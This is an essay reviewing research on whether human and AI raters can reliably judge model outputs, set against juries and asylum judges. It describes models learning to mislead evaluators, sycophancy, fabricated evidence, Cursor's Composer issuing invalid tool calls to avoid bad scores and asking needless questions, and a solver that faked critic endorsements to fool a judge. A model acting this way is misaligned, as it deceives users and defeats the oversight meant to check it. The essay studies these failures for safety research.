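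People score better in the table, but the scoring method favors them. Kohli treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, so a mistake that most people make counted as correct. We therefore can't use these figures to detect the shared errors that would worry us most when people rate superhuman outputs.

A developer might reduce the correlation by choosing more varied judges, but this does little for accuracy if the added judges are often wrong. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of three leading models from different companies reached 93.3%.

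Human raters can make the same errors because they do the same job. If everyone has seven minutes, everyone may skip the same difficult step in the bridge calculation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) hypothesizes that stressful working conditions might also push raters' preferences in the same direction, but notes that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content rather than compare answers. The paper also distinguishes shared bias from correlated errors. A bias that pushes everyone the same way survives averaging even if raters' errors are otherwise independent. Correlation is a separate problem that makes the average less precise than it looks.

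A shared bias matters more in training than in court because a reward model applies it to outputs that nobody rated. Jurors who trust confident engineers too much may reach the wrong verdict about a bridge, but the court has to hold another trial before the same bias can affect a verdict about a tunnel. If raters trust confident answers too much, the reward model can learn to score confidence highly in answers about tunnels, medicine and tax law as well. Wu's results show how readily a reward model picks up superficial features. After Wu swapped half the labels at random, which left no information about which answers people preferred, the model still tended to give longer responses higher scores.

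### Choices that raters don't recognise

A developer who counts votes also assumes that each vote reflects a judgement. In March 2026, Wu published a test of this assumption using choice blindness, a method in which an experimenter secretly switches a person's choice to see whether they notice. Fifty people from Prolific each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After each of ten choices, a new page showed one response as the person's selection and asked why they had chosen it. In four of those ten cases, it showed the response they had rejected.

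Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected. One participant had chosen an answer explaining how people came to associate the planet Venus with the devil. The page then displayed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

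This doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong. The original choice might have been sound, and in 69 of the 200 cases the written reason fitted the response the person had actually chosen, so some memory of the preference survived. The page also displayed only one response, whereas rating platforms often keep both on screen and may not ask for a reason. The sample was small, and AI models did most of the work of classifying the reasons. It may be more worrying that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%, though many of the pairs may have been so close that people had little reason to prefer either response.

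Jurors would almost certainly notice if a clerk swapped their verdict after a week-long trial. American courts guard against a milder version of this problem by letting the parties have the jurors polled, with each one confirming the verdict aloud before the judge dismisses them. A polled juror can still be wrong about the bridge, but the recorded verdict is at least the one the juror meant to give.

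In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that some ratings don't reflect any preference. They found a rater in PRISM who scored the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the assistant greeted them and offered help. Survey researchers call answers like these non-attitudes, meaning that the person has no opinion but answers because somebody asked.

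Researchers found 683 cases in which the same PRISM participant had scored two identical or nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these cases. The exchanges were identical in 44 of the 136, and the researchers classed 25 of those 44 as non-attitudes. They had selected these cases for being inconsistent, so that proportion can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

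Wording also affected the ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harm and rated a reworded version 0. Across pairs of equivalent requests, though, 71% of the ratings differed by 15 points or less, and 17% differed by more than 30.

Collecting more ratings would average out this inconsistency if it were random, but the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests about 13 points less harmful on average, so their ratings leaned in one direction. Part of that gap may come from the scale itself, because someone who gives nearly everything 100 will look very consistent. There is also no ground truth for harm that could show which group was closer to being right. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the simpler explanation that some raters weren't paying attention, but point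 out that the inconsistency persisted among people who had passed attention checks.

Greetings and judgements of harm are very different from structural engineering, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. To the bridge rater, neither answer is clearly better. A rater who can't follow the equations still has to choose one, and may go by length, layout or tone. If many raters use the same cue, their guesses will be correlated, and averaging more of them won't give the right answer.

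### Asylum judges

Courts also make quick decisions in volume, which lets us see how well trained judges do under those conditions. In American immigration courts, a single judge decides whether an asylum applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, often based mainly on whether the applicant's story is believable. In 2018, the Justice Department set judges a target of 700 completed cases a year, or about three every working day, counting asylum and other deportation cases. It later dropped the target. Dana Leigh Marks, an immigration judge who led the judges' union, compared the work to hearing death penalty cases in a traffic court.

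The outcome of a case depends heavily on which judge hears it. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. Differences between the applicants could explain some of that gap, but courts generally assign cases without regard to their merits, so it is hard to believe that the two judges applied the same standard.

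The order of the cases also matters, though much less. In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied about 150,000 asylum decisions. They found that judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to deny an application if they had granted the previous one, and estimated that the order of cases changed up to about 2% of decisions. Their preferred explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar results is due to end. After several deserving applicants, a judge with this belief would think the next one less likely to be genuine. They couldn't completely rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong case makes the next one look weak.

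Deciding more cases doesn't correct these errors. An applicant assigned to a strict judge isn't helped by a lenient judge's decisions in other cases, and averaging the two judges' decisions would give a reasonable overall rate without correcting any individual decision. The asylum courts therefore give little reason to trust quick decisions, even those made by professionals who know that someone's life may depend on the result.

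A developer can deal with the same two problems more easily than asylum courts, which can't spread one applicant's case over hundreds of judges. The developer can randomly assign outputs to many raters at almost no cost, and strict and lenient raters will then roughly cancel out in the reward model. If one strict rater handles all the engineering questions, the reward model may learn that rater's standard for engineering. Shuffling the queue separately for each rater turns an order effect into random noise, whereas giving everyone the same queue makes it a shared error.

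### Are the stakes of a rating really low?

One random mistake among 160,800 labels will almost never make a noticeable difference to the model, so an individual rater has little reason to be careful. A juror knows that the verdict may depend on one vote, whereas a rater who spends an hour checking the bridge calculation will probably change nothing and may miss the time target. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that errors caused by the order of decisions were larger when decision-makers had weaker incentives to be accurate. A developer can pay for accuracy on questions with known answers, but that gives raters no direct reason to take care over questions nobody can check.

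When raters share a mistake, the important decisions are the ones that affect every rating at once, such as the instructions, the time limit and the choice of raters, so the stakes of a single rating are the wrong measure. Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed whether the majority classified a request as harmful for 18.6% of the requests in PluriHarms. They haven't shown that a model trained on the remaining ratings would be better, but a choice that changes the training data that much is not low-stakes.

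Those choices eventually affect everyone who uses the model. If seven-minute ratings teach it a habit that adds one wrong answer in every 1,000, it will give 10,000 more wrong answers for every 10 million questions. A mistaken bridge verdict could cost one company a lot of money, but it wouldn't lead every other engineer to make the same mistake.

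## When verdicts train the persuader

Developers use ratings to change an AI model, and this training makes whatever raters approved more common, including wrong answers they failed to catch. Over a long training run, a rare way of misleading raters can become the model's usual way of answering, even though nobody intended it and the raters are as careful as before. Experts who testify in court also learn what persuades juries, but far more slowly.

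### How approval changes a model

RLHF is a loop, because raters or a reward model then score the altered model's new answers. Suppose a model answers 100 engineering questions and gets half of them right. Raters approve 45 of the 50 correct answers and 5 of the 50 wrong ones, so their false positive rate is 10%. Each of those 5 wrong answers hides its mistake in a long derivation that nobody checks. If training left only the kinds of answer that raters approved, 90% of the model's new answers would be correct, up from 50%. But every remaining wrong answer would hide its mistake in a long derivation, and raters would approve nearly all of them. Their false positive rate would rise from 10% to almost 100%, even though the raters themselves hadn't changed.

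A false positive rate therefore depends on the model as well as the raters, so it can go out of date when the model changes. Juries' record, however good, calls for the same caution because it comes from cases in which nobody had trained the witnesses on thousands of earlier verdicts.

### Three kinds of answer

The economist Joshua Gans gives an example in which training makes a model worse, although its ratings start out as a good guide to quality. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, supposes that a model gives three kinds of answer to a question. For the bridge, they might be a sound analysis, a rough one, and an impressive one with a hidden flaw:

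| Kind of answer | Starting share | True quality | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Rough | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Impressive but flawed | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Quality here means the probability that an answer is acceptable. Each rating is weighted 60% on quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature that raters like, and the flawed answer gets full marks for that feature.

Training then changes the shares according to the formula

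new share = old share × e^(rating/*t*) / total

where the total is whatever makes the new shares add up to 1. The number *t* sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, so a smaller *t* means stronger training. The formula is the exact solution to a standard RLHF objective, which is to maximise the average rating minus *t* times a measure of how far the model has moved from where it started. Real training only approximates it.

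Gans calculates the average quality before training and the limit it approaches as *t* shrinks to zero. The formula also gives the values in between:

| Training | Sound | Rough | Flawed | Average rating | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| *t* = 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| *t* = 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| *t* = 0.01 | 77% | under 1% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
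| *t* = 0.002 | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

The average rating rises all the way down the table, but quality rises and then collapses. At first, training mainly replaces rough answers with sound ones, because the gap between their ratings is large and both are common. At *t* = 0.1, the ratio of sound to rough answers grows about fourfold, while the ratio of flawed to sound answers grows only 22%. By *t* = 0.01, hardly any rough answers remain, so the only change left is from sound answers to flawed ones. The flawed answer's rating is just 0.02 higher than the sound answer's, but at *t* = 0.002 that difference multiplies the ratio of flawed to sound answers by about 22,000.

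In this model, rarity does little to keep the flawed answer from overtaking the sound one. If the flawed answer started out 100 times rarer, training would have to be only about two and a half times as strong for it to overtake. But real training can reinforce only answers the AI produces. With a starting share of 0.02%, the flawed answer would have an 18% chance of appearing at all in 1,000 attempts.

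A developer who tested the raters before training would find nothing wrong, because the correlation between rating and quality is then 0.88. At *t* = 0.01, the raters still apply the same standard, but the correlation is almost −1 because nearly all of the model's answers are now of two kinds, and the worse kind has the higher rating.

Researchers disagree about how general this rise and fall is. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that flawed ratings need not produce it. If raters scored every answer too high by the same amount, they would still rank the answers correctly, and stronger training would do no harm. A score can also rise while quality stays flat. The paper cites an experiment by Wahi in which a change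 to a model's prompt raised its rationale alignment score from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary, without making the model more precise at identifying defects.

In the three-answer example, the effect of stronger training depends on which answer raters score highest. If they had given the flawed answer 0.60 instead of 0.64, stronger training would have pushed average quality up towards 0.9. Training can therefore still improve quality when ratings are quite inaccurate, as long as the highest rating doesn't go to a bad answer. That is hard to guarantee when the model can produce answers whose flaws raters can't see.

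### Which biases training amplifies

Training also reduces mistakes that raters usually notice, so we need to know when it makes a bias worse. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. Under weak training, sycophancy rises if the agreeing answers the model already produces score higher on average than its corrections. Under strong training, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can increase it even if corrections score better on average, which is how the flawed analysis of the bridge won.

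The size of the change also depends on how often the model already agrees with a user's false belief. If it does so in a share *p* of its answers, the change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) times the reward gap. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time but about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time, so a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs changes slowly at first.

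To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They had a model write 64 answers that went along with each mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several new answers to each of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of answers generated. On the other questions, which were the majority, the corrections scored higher and the same procedure made sycophancy less common.

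Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because people with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that shares it. Courts avoid this by excluding jurors who have a stake in the case. Developers can avoid it by having someone else rate the answers, but not when they train on their own users' reactions.

### How courts select for persuasiveness

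Courts reward persuasive witnesses, though they don't train them. If the bridge owner wins, other owners' lawyers may want to hire the same engineer. In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished "repeat players", such as insurance companies, from "one-shotters", who may go to court once in their lives. Repeat players can learn from each case, build relationships with specialists, and settle the cases they expect to lose. Jury verdicts are therefore partly the result of earlier verdicts.

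Lawyers can also practise in mock trials, where they present a shortened version of the case to people recruited from the area, listen to them deliberate and change whatever didn't work. Jury consultants help with this and with choosing jurors. The profession dates from the early 1970s, when social scientists surveyed residents of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, to help defend a group of antiwar activists. The jury deadlocked on the main charges, though nobody can tell how much the survey contributed.

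Juries earned their record while hearing experts whom lawyers had chosen partly for their ability to persuade. If any selection for persuasiveness ruined the accuracy of the people judging, jury verdicts would already be worthless, and the argument from precedent would fail because it assumes that juries are reliable. The comparison with AI therefore depends on how strong the selection is.

More attempts make a search more likely to find something misleading. Suppose engineers come in the same mix as the three kinds of answer, and a lawyer hires whichever of five candidates would most impress a jury. The chance that the five include an impressive but flawed engineer is about 10%. The hired engineer's quality averages 0.84, compared with 0.74 for a random choice. With 100 candidates, the chance of including an impressive but flawed one rises to 87%, and average quality falls to 0.47. Lawyers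 can seldom try out more than a few experts, and a mock trial can cost tens of thousands of dollars, but a developer can have a model produce 100 answers for very little money.

Experts also learn less from verdicts than a model learns from ratings. An engineer who testified in ten trials a year for 30 years would see 300 verdicts, some of them years after preparing the testimony. Each verdict would cover the whole case, so the engineer couldn't tell whether the testimony, the lawyer's closing speech or the facts had persuaded the jury. In training, each answer gets its own score, often alongside other answers to the same question, which makes it much easier to find out what worked. Training can also happen very fast. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its coding model Composer on customers' reactions and releases a new version every five hours, according to a summary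 on daily.dev.

Jurors change with every trial, while a reward model usually stays the same for a whole stage of training. An engineer who learns at one trial that the jury trusts detailed diagrams can't be sure that the next jury will, so it only helps to learn weaknesses that most juries share. A model can also exploit the quirks of one reward model, as researchers have found in controlled runs with AI judges. But turnover has a drawback for courts, because new jurors don't know what fooled the last jury, whereas a developer can warn raters about a trick or collect new ratings of the model's latest answers.

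In a trial, both sides have hired an expert. Both bridge engineers may be more persuasive than the average engineer, and these advantages partly cancel out. Galanter's point was that they don't cancel out if only one side is a repeat player, meaning a party that goes to court often. In ordinary rating, the raters have no trained opponent to argue against the AI for them.

### People who judged a model before and after training

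*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect on people. The team trained small models on two tasks and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork, who could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, ten university students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained model.

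Wen and colleagues trained the reading model once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and once with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. They had noticed that evaluators usually tried only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

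| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the task-specific reward, the false positive rate on reading questions rose by 24.1 percentage points. Overall approval rose by only 6.0 points, which suggests that evaluators also approved fewer of the correct answers. Evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

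The trained reading model invented or cherry-picked evidence and built consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote and still didn't work. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry because they hadn't asked for it and believed they were using a standard training procedure.

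### The dispute over that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the procedure was standard. They examined the code and concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs may explain much of the result.

In the reading task, the code cut each story down to 482 tokens before showing it to the model, which was usually too little to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story, so they couldn't check whether an argument's quotations were real. Giving the right answer wouldn't have earned the model more, so it could raise its score only by sounding more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model picked the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. They found a milder version of the problem in the programming task, where the code cut off the end of about 30% of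 the problem descriptions.

They then corrected the reading experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to a model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. The corrected run took about three days and used 30,000 scored answers, 100 times as many verdicts as the bridge engineer would see in a career.

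The correction doesn't settle how easily a trained model misleads people, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part of the study with human evaluators. They also didn't rerun the programming task or the reading task with the other reward model. The missing text may not be the whole explanation. When they removed the full story again but kept their other changes, accuracy dropped sharply, but it didn't fall as the reward rose.

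Chandna and colleagues consider it clearly true in theory that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when companies use paid raters and a properly built training process.

The original team replied that the setup was realistic. They said cutting long texts is common, especially at companies with less computing power, and that they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. Their critics answered that the paper hadn't mentioned either choice.

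The reply has some force for the bridge rater, who also can't check an answer against the facts. But a superhuman model would have more knowledge than its raters, while this one had almost as little as the reward model that scored it. In the original experiment neither model had the story, and in the corrected one both did. Neither experiment paired a model that has the whole story with a reward model that doesn't, which would be closest to the situation we care about. Such a model could earn approval by being right or by being convincing, and these results don't show which would be easier for it to learn.

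### Shopping assistants that please the customer

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, July 2025) did give the model information that the user lacked. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of bullshit, which is speech produced without concern for whether it is true. The study examined AI shopping assistants before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. A customer asked for a product with a particular feature. The assistant's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the question open.

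After training, one of the models, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature in 67.9% of the cases where it had information to the contrary, up from 11.8%. Where the information was missing, it made the claim 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9%. Since the three situations were equally common, we can calculate that the model's information supported about 73% of its claims that a product had the feature before training, but only 39% afterwards.

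Liang and colleagues estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers, and found that its claims had come to match those beliefs less closely. The model therefore didn't seem to have become confused about the products. It also produced more statements that were true but misleading, like Samuel Bronston's answer about his Swiss bank account, and the estimated harm to a customer from each such statement nearly doubled.

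People did little of the judging, however. OpenAI's o3-mini labelled the misleading language, and the researchers checked its labels in two studies with 1,200 and 300 participants. o3-mini matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time, but the participants agreed with one another only slightly more than by chance. The share of answers given the top satisfaction rating rose to over 80%, but the paper attributes these ratings to "evaluators", who may not have been people. The study is therefore better evidence of how training changed the model's claims than of how it affected human judgement. The effects were also much smaller outside the shopping task. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, each kind of misleading language became only about 8% to 10% more frequent.

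### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case involving real users happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged impulsive decisions and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

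Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, realized by Sunday that something was wrong, and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

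The trial with users failed as a check because it depended on the same kind of approval as the training. If users like flattery, a model trained on their approval will flatter them, and they will then approve of the new model. The expert testers were more useful because they judged the model in a different way. A court would have the same problem if it asked jurors whether they had found a witness convincing to test whether the witness had deceived them.

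OpenAI's account is credible in that it admits a mistake, but it doesn't prove that the thumbs-up signal was the cause. The company made several changes at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and didn't publish a version of the model trained without that signal. The raters were also the users who had asked the questions and been flattered by the answers. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture would suggest that paid raters judging answers to other people's questions might have been less susceptible.

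### Later cases

Sycophancy has proved hard to remove. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes Stanford University research on the known weaknesses of language models. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but sycophancy got worse. In May 2026, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. As of October 2026, OpenAI was still working to make ChatGPT more willing to contradict its users, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*. These reports don't show that ratings caused the problem, since models can also learn flattery from their training text before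 any rating begins.

Cursor's coding model, Composer, is a more direct example of the loop. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions known as tool calls. Cursor originally left answers with invalid tool calls out of its training data. According to Cursor, Composer learned to issue an invalid call whenever it was likely to fail at a task, because it then avoided a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user unnecessary questions.

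The training still helped overall. The daily.dev summary reports that users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Cursor treats each trick the model finds as a bug report, which works well when the trick leaves an obvious trace, such as a broken tool call. But a wrong answer about the bridge that convinces every rater leaves no such trace, and the developer would see only that the ratings had gone up.

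## Training runs against a fixed judge, with and without an opponent

To find out whether rising approval is deserved, researchers need tasks whose correct answers they know but keep out of training. Mathematics problems work well. The researchers reward a model only for convincing an AI judge, and use the answer key to count how many of its solutions are correct. They also freeze the judge, so training changes only the model. If the judge then approves more solutions while fewer of them are correct, the model must have become better at winning approval for wrong solutions, since the judge can't have become more lenient. Researchers call this judge hacking.

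### Small models and seven judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran the experiment without an opponent. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on school word problems. Each model wrote eight solutions to each problem. A judge read each solution and gave a one-word verdict on whether the final answer was correct. Training then raised the probability of the solutions that scored above the average of the eight.

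These are the results for the smaller model on 200 new problems after 150 rounds of training:

| Judge | Solutions accepted | Solutions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% to 100% | 33% to 9% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 57% to 91% | 33% to 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 47% to 58% | 33% to 33% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 60% to 91% | 33% to 11% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 60% to 88% | 33% to 30% |
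| OLMo, 1 billion | 62% to 100% | 33% to 2% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 59% to 94% | 33% to 21% |

The first row is an average of two runs. By the end, that judge accepted almost every solution, though more than nine in ten were wrong.

Most of the accepted errors were ordinary. In one solution that the largest Qwen judge approved, three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Every step was right until the last, which gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Of 220 accepted solutions marked as wrong, 127 used the wrong plan and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. For each of these seven judges, the wrong solutions it accepted were shorter on average than the wrong solutions it rejected.

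Wang also trained both models on the answer key. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the judges caused its failure to improve when it was trained on their verdicts. The smaller model made no detectable progress with the key, and might not have improved under any judge. But its final accuracy was 32% with the key and 9% with the weakest Qwen judge, so training for that judge's approval made it less accurate.

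### The judge's skill or the gap

Stronger judges held up better. This may be because only the judge's own skill matters, or because it matters how far the judge is ahead of the model or behind it. If only skill matters, a good rater of superhuman outputs will be about as hard to fool when next year's model arrives, but if the gap matters, the same rater will become less reliable each time the models improve.

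Before training, Wang measured each judge's skill as the probability that it would score a random correct solution above a random wrong one. Wang then measured hacking as the rise in the judge's false positive rate, as a share of the largest possible rise. For the smaller trained model, this share was about 98% with the smallest Qwen judge, 82% with the middle one and 37% with the largest. Judge size was a poor predictor of hacking across model families, since the share was 85% with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

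Two comparisons, chosen in advance, count against the gap explanation. In the first, the smaller model faced the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger model faced the 7-billion one. The 3-billion judge had the bigger lead over its model, so under the gap explanation it should have taken at least as many rounds to reach 50% on the measure of depth. It took about 26 rounds, while the 7-billion judge took about 90. The second comparison showed the same pattern, with 19 rounds against 37.

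Across all 12 combinations of model and judge, the depth of hacking had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's skill and −0.30 with the gap, which Wang calculated by subtracting the model's skill from the judge's. The confidence interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Twelve combinations can't separate the two explanations because there were only two models, and for each model, the judges rank in the same order by skill as by gap. Only comparisons between the two models can tell the explanations apart. The combinations also reuse the same judges, so they aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence.

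The experiment also barely tested judges weaker than the model they rate, which is the case that matters most here. Only one judge was smaller than its model, and it could solve the problems about as well (58.5% against 61%). Engels and colleagues' games suggested that oversight gets harder as the capability gap grows, but those games used different tasks and involved no training on the judge's verdicts.

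### A judge who solves the problem first

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether adding judges or using better ones helps, on the same kind of word problems. A model judged its own solutions and then trained on the verdicts. The share of its solutions that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning.

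The wrong solutions also fooled judges not used in training. A judge more than three times as large accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. The share accepted by a panel of three judges from different companies, all of which had to agree, rose from 44% to 55%. Wang found less transfer between judges. Wrong solutions that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, so we can't assume that every trick transfers.

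The judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the model's, compared with 72% when it was merely told to work the problem out again. A judge that works independently and accepts only a matching answer will approve a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. In this experiment, the judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the model had got wrong.

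For the same reason, the method won't help the bridge rater, who has no answer to commit to. A rater who guessed at the cause of the collapse and rejected every analysis that gave a different cause would reject most of the good ones.

### Training with a critic

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind added an opponent to the training. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which replaces RLHF's human raters with AI judges. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in a difficult American competition for secondary-school students. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was the weaker of the two for most of the training.

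Each round went as follows:

1. A solver reasons in private and writes out a solution.
2. In the debate version, a critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads whatever the two have written, but not their private reasoning, and decides eight times whether the solver's final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six verdicts favour the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

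A single model plays both parts and learns from both.

Without the critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments written as if by the judge or a critic. One problem was to count the orders in which a secretary might type the letters remaining after lunch. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, the secretary always types the one on top of the pile, and letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime. The solver answered 128 and added several invented endorsements, including "Bob can't find flaws". Bob was the critic's name, but no critic had taken part. The judge approved the answer, but the correct number is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The solver had assumed it always came first after lunch.

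The judge changed its behaviour too, although nobody had retrained it. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it increasingly repeated the solver's steps instead of checking them.

These tricks also transfer easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model against the answer key, it scored much higher on the training problems than on unseen ones. When they trained against the judge, the gap was much smaller. They attribute this to the judge having the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the question. A model might therefore learn a trick that works everywhere from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool.

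With the critic, the judge's accuracy held roughly steady for much longer, the impersonations disappeared, and the solver's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. The solver's peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. Training on the answer key (verifiable rewards) reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key.

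Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate really had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent evidence, and it uses three runs without a critic and four with one.

### Why the plateau matters more than the peak

The two-point gain is the difference between the runs' peak accuracies, and finding those peaks requires an answer key. A developer training a model to diagnose bridge failures doesn't have one. Reward keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall, so the developer can't tell when to stop and may end up with a much worse model than the run produced halfway through. A method that reaches good accuracy and stays there is more useful to this developer than one with a slightly higher peak.

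Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts match the truth perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. A judge who approves 45 of 50 correct answers and 5 of 50 wrong ones scores 0.8. A judge who approves 45 of each scores 0, because it approves correct and wrong answers at the same rate. The coefficient fell steadily when there was no critic.

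The two-player training may have been stable partly because it was slower. To keep it under control, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so it would have taken longer to go wrong anyway. But the solver also reached a higher peak, so it hadn't merely learned less. When the researchers matched earlier and later versions of the two players against each other, neither player seemed to improve much after the first 40% of training. A much longer run might still have broken down.

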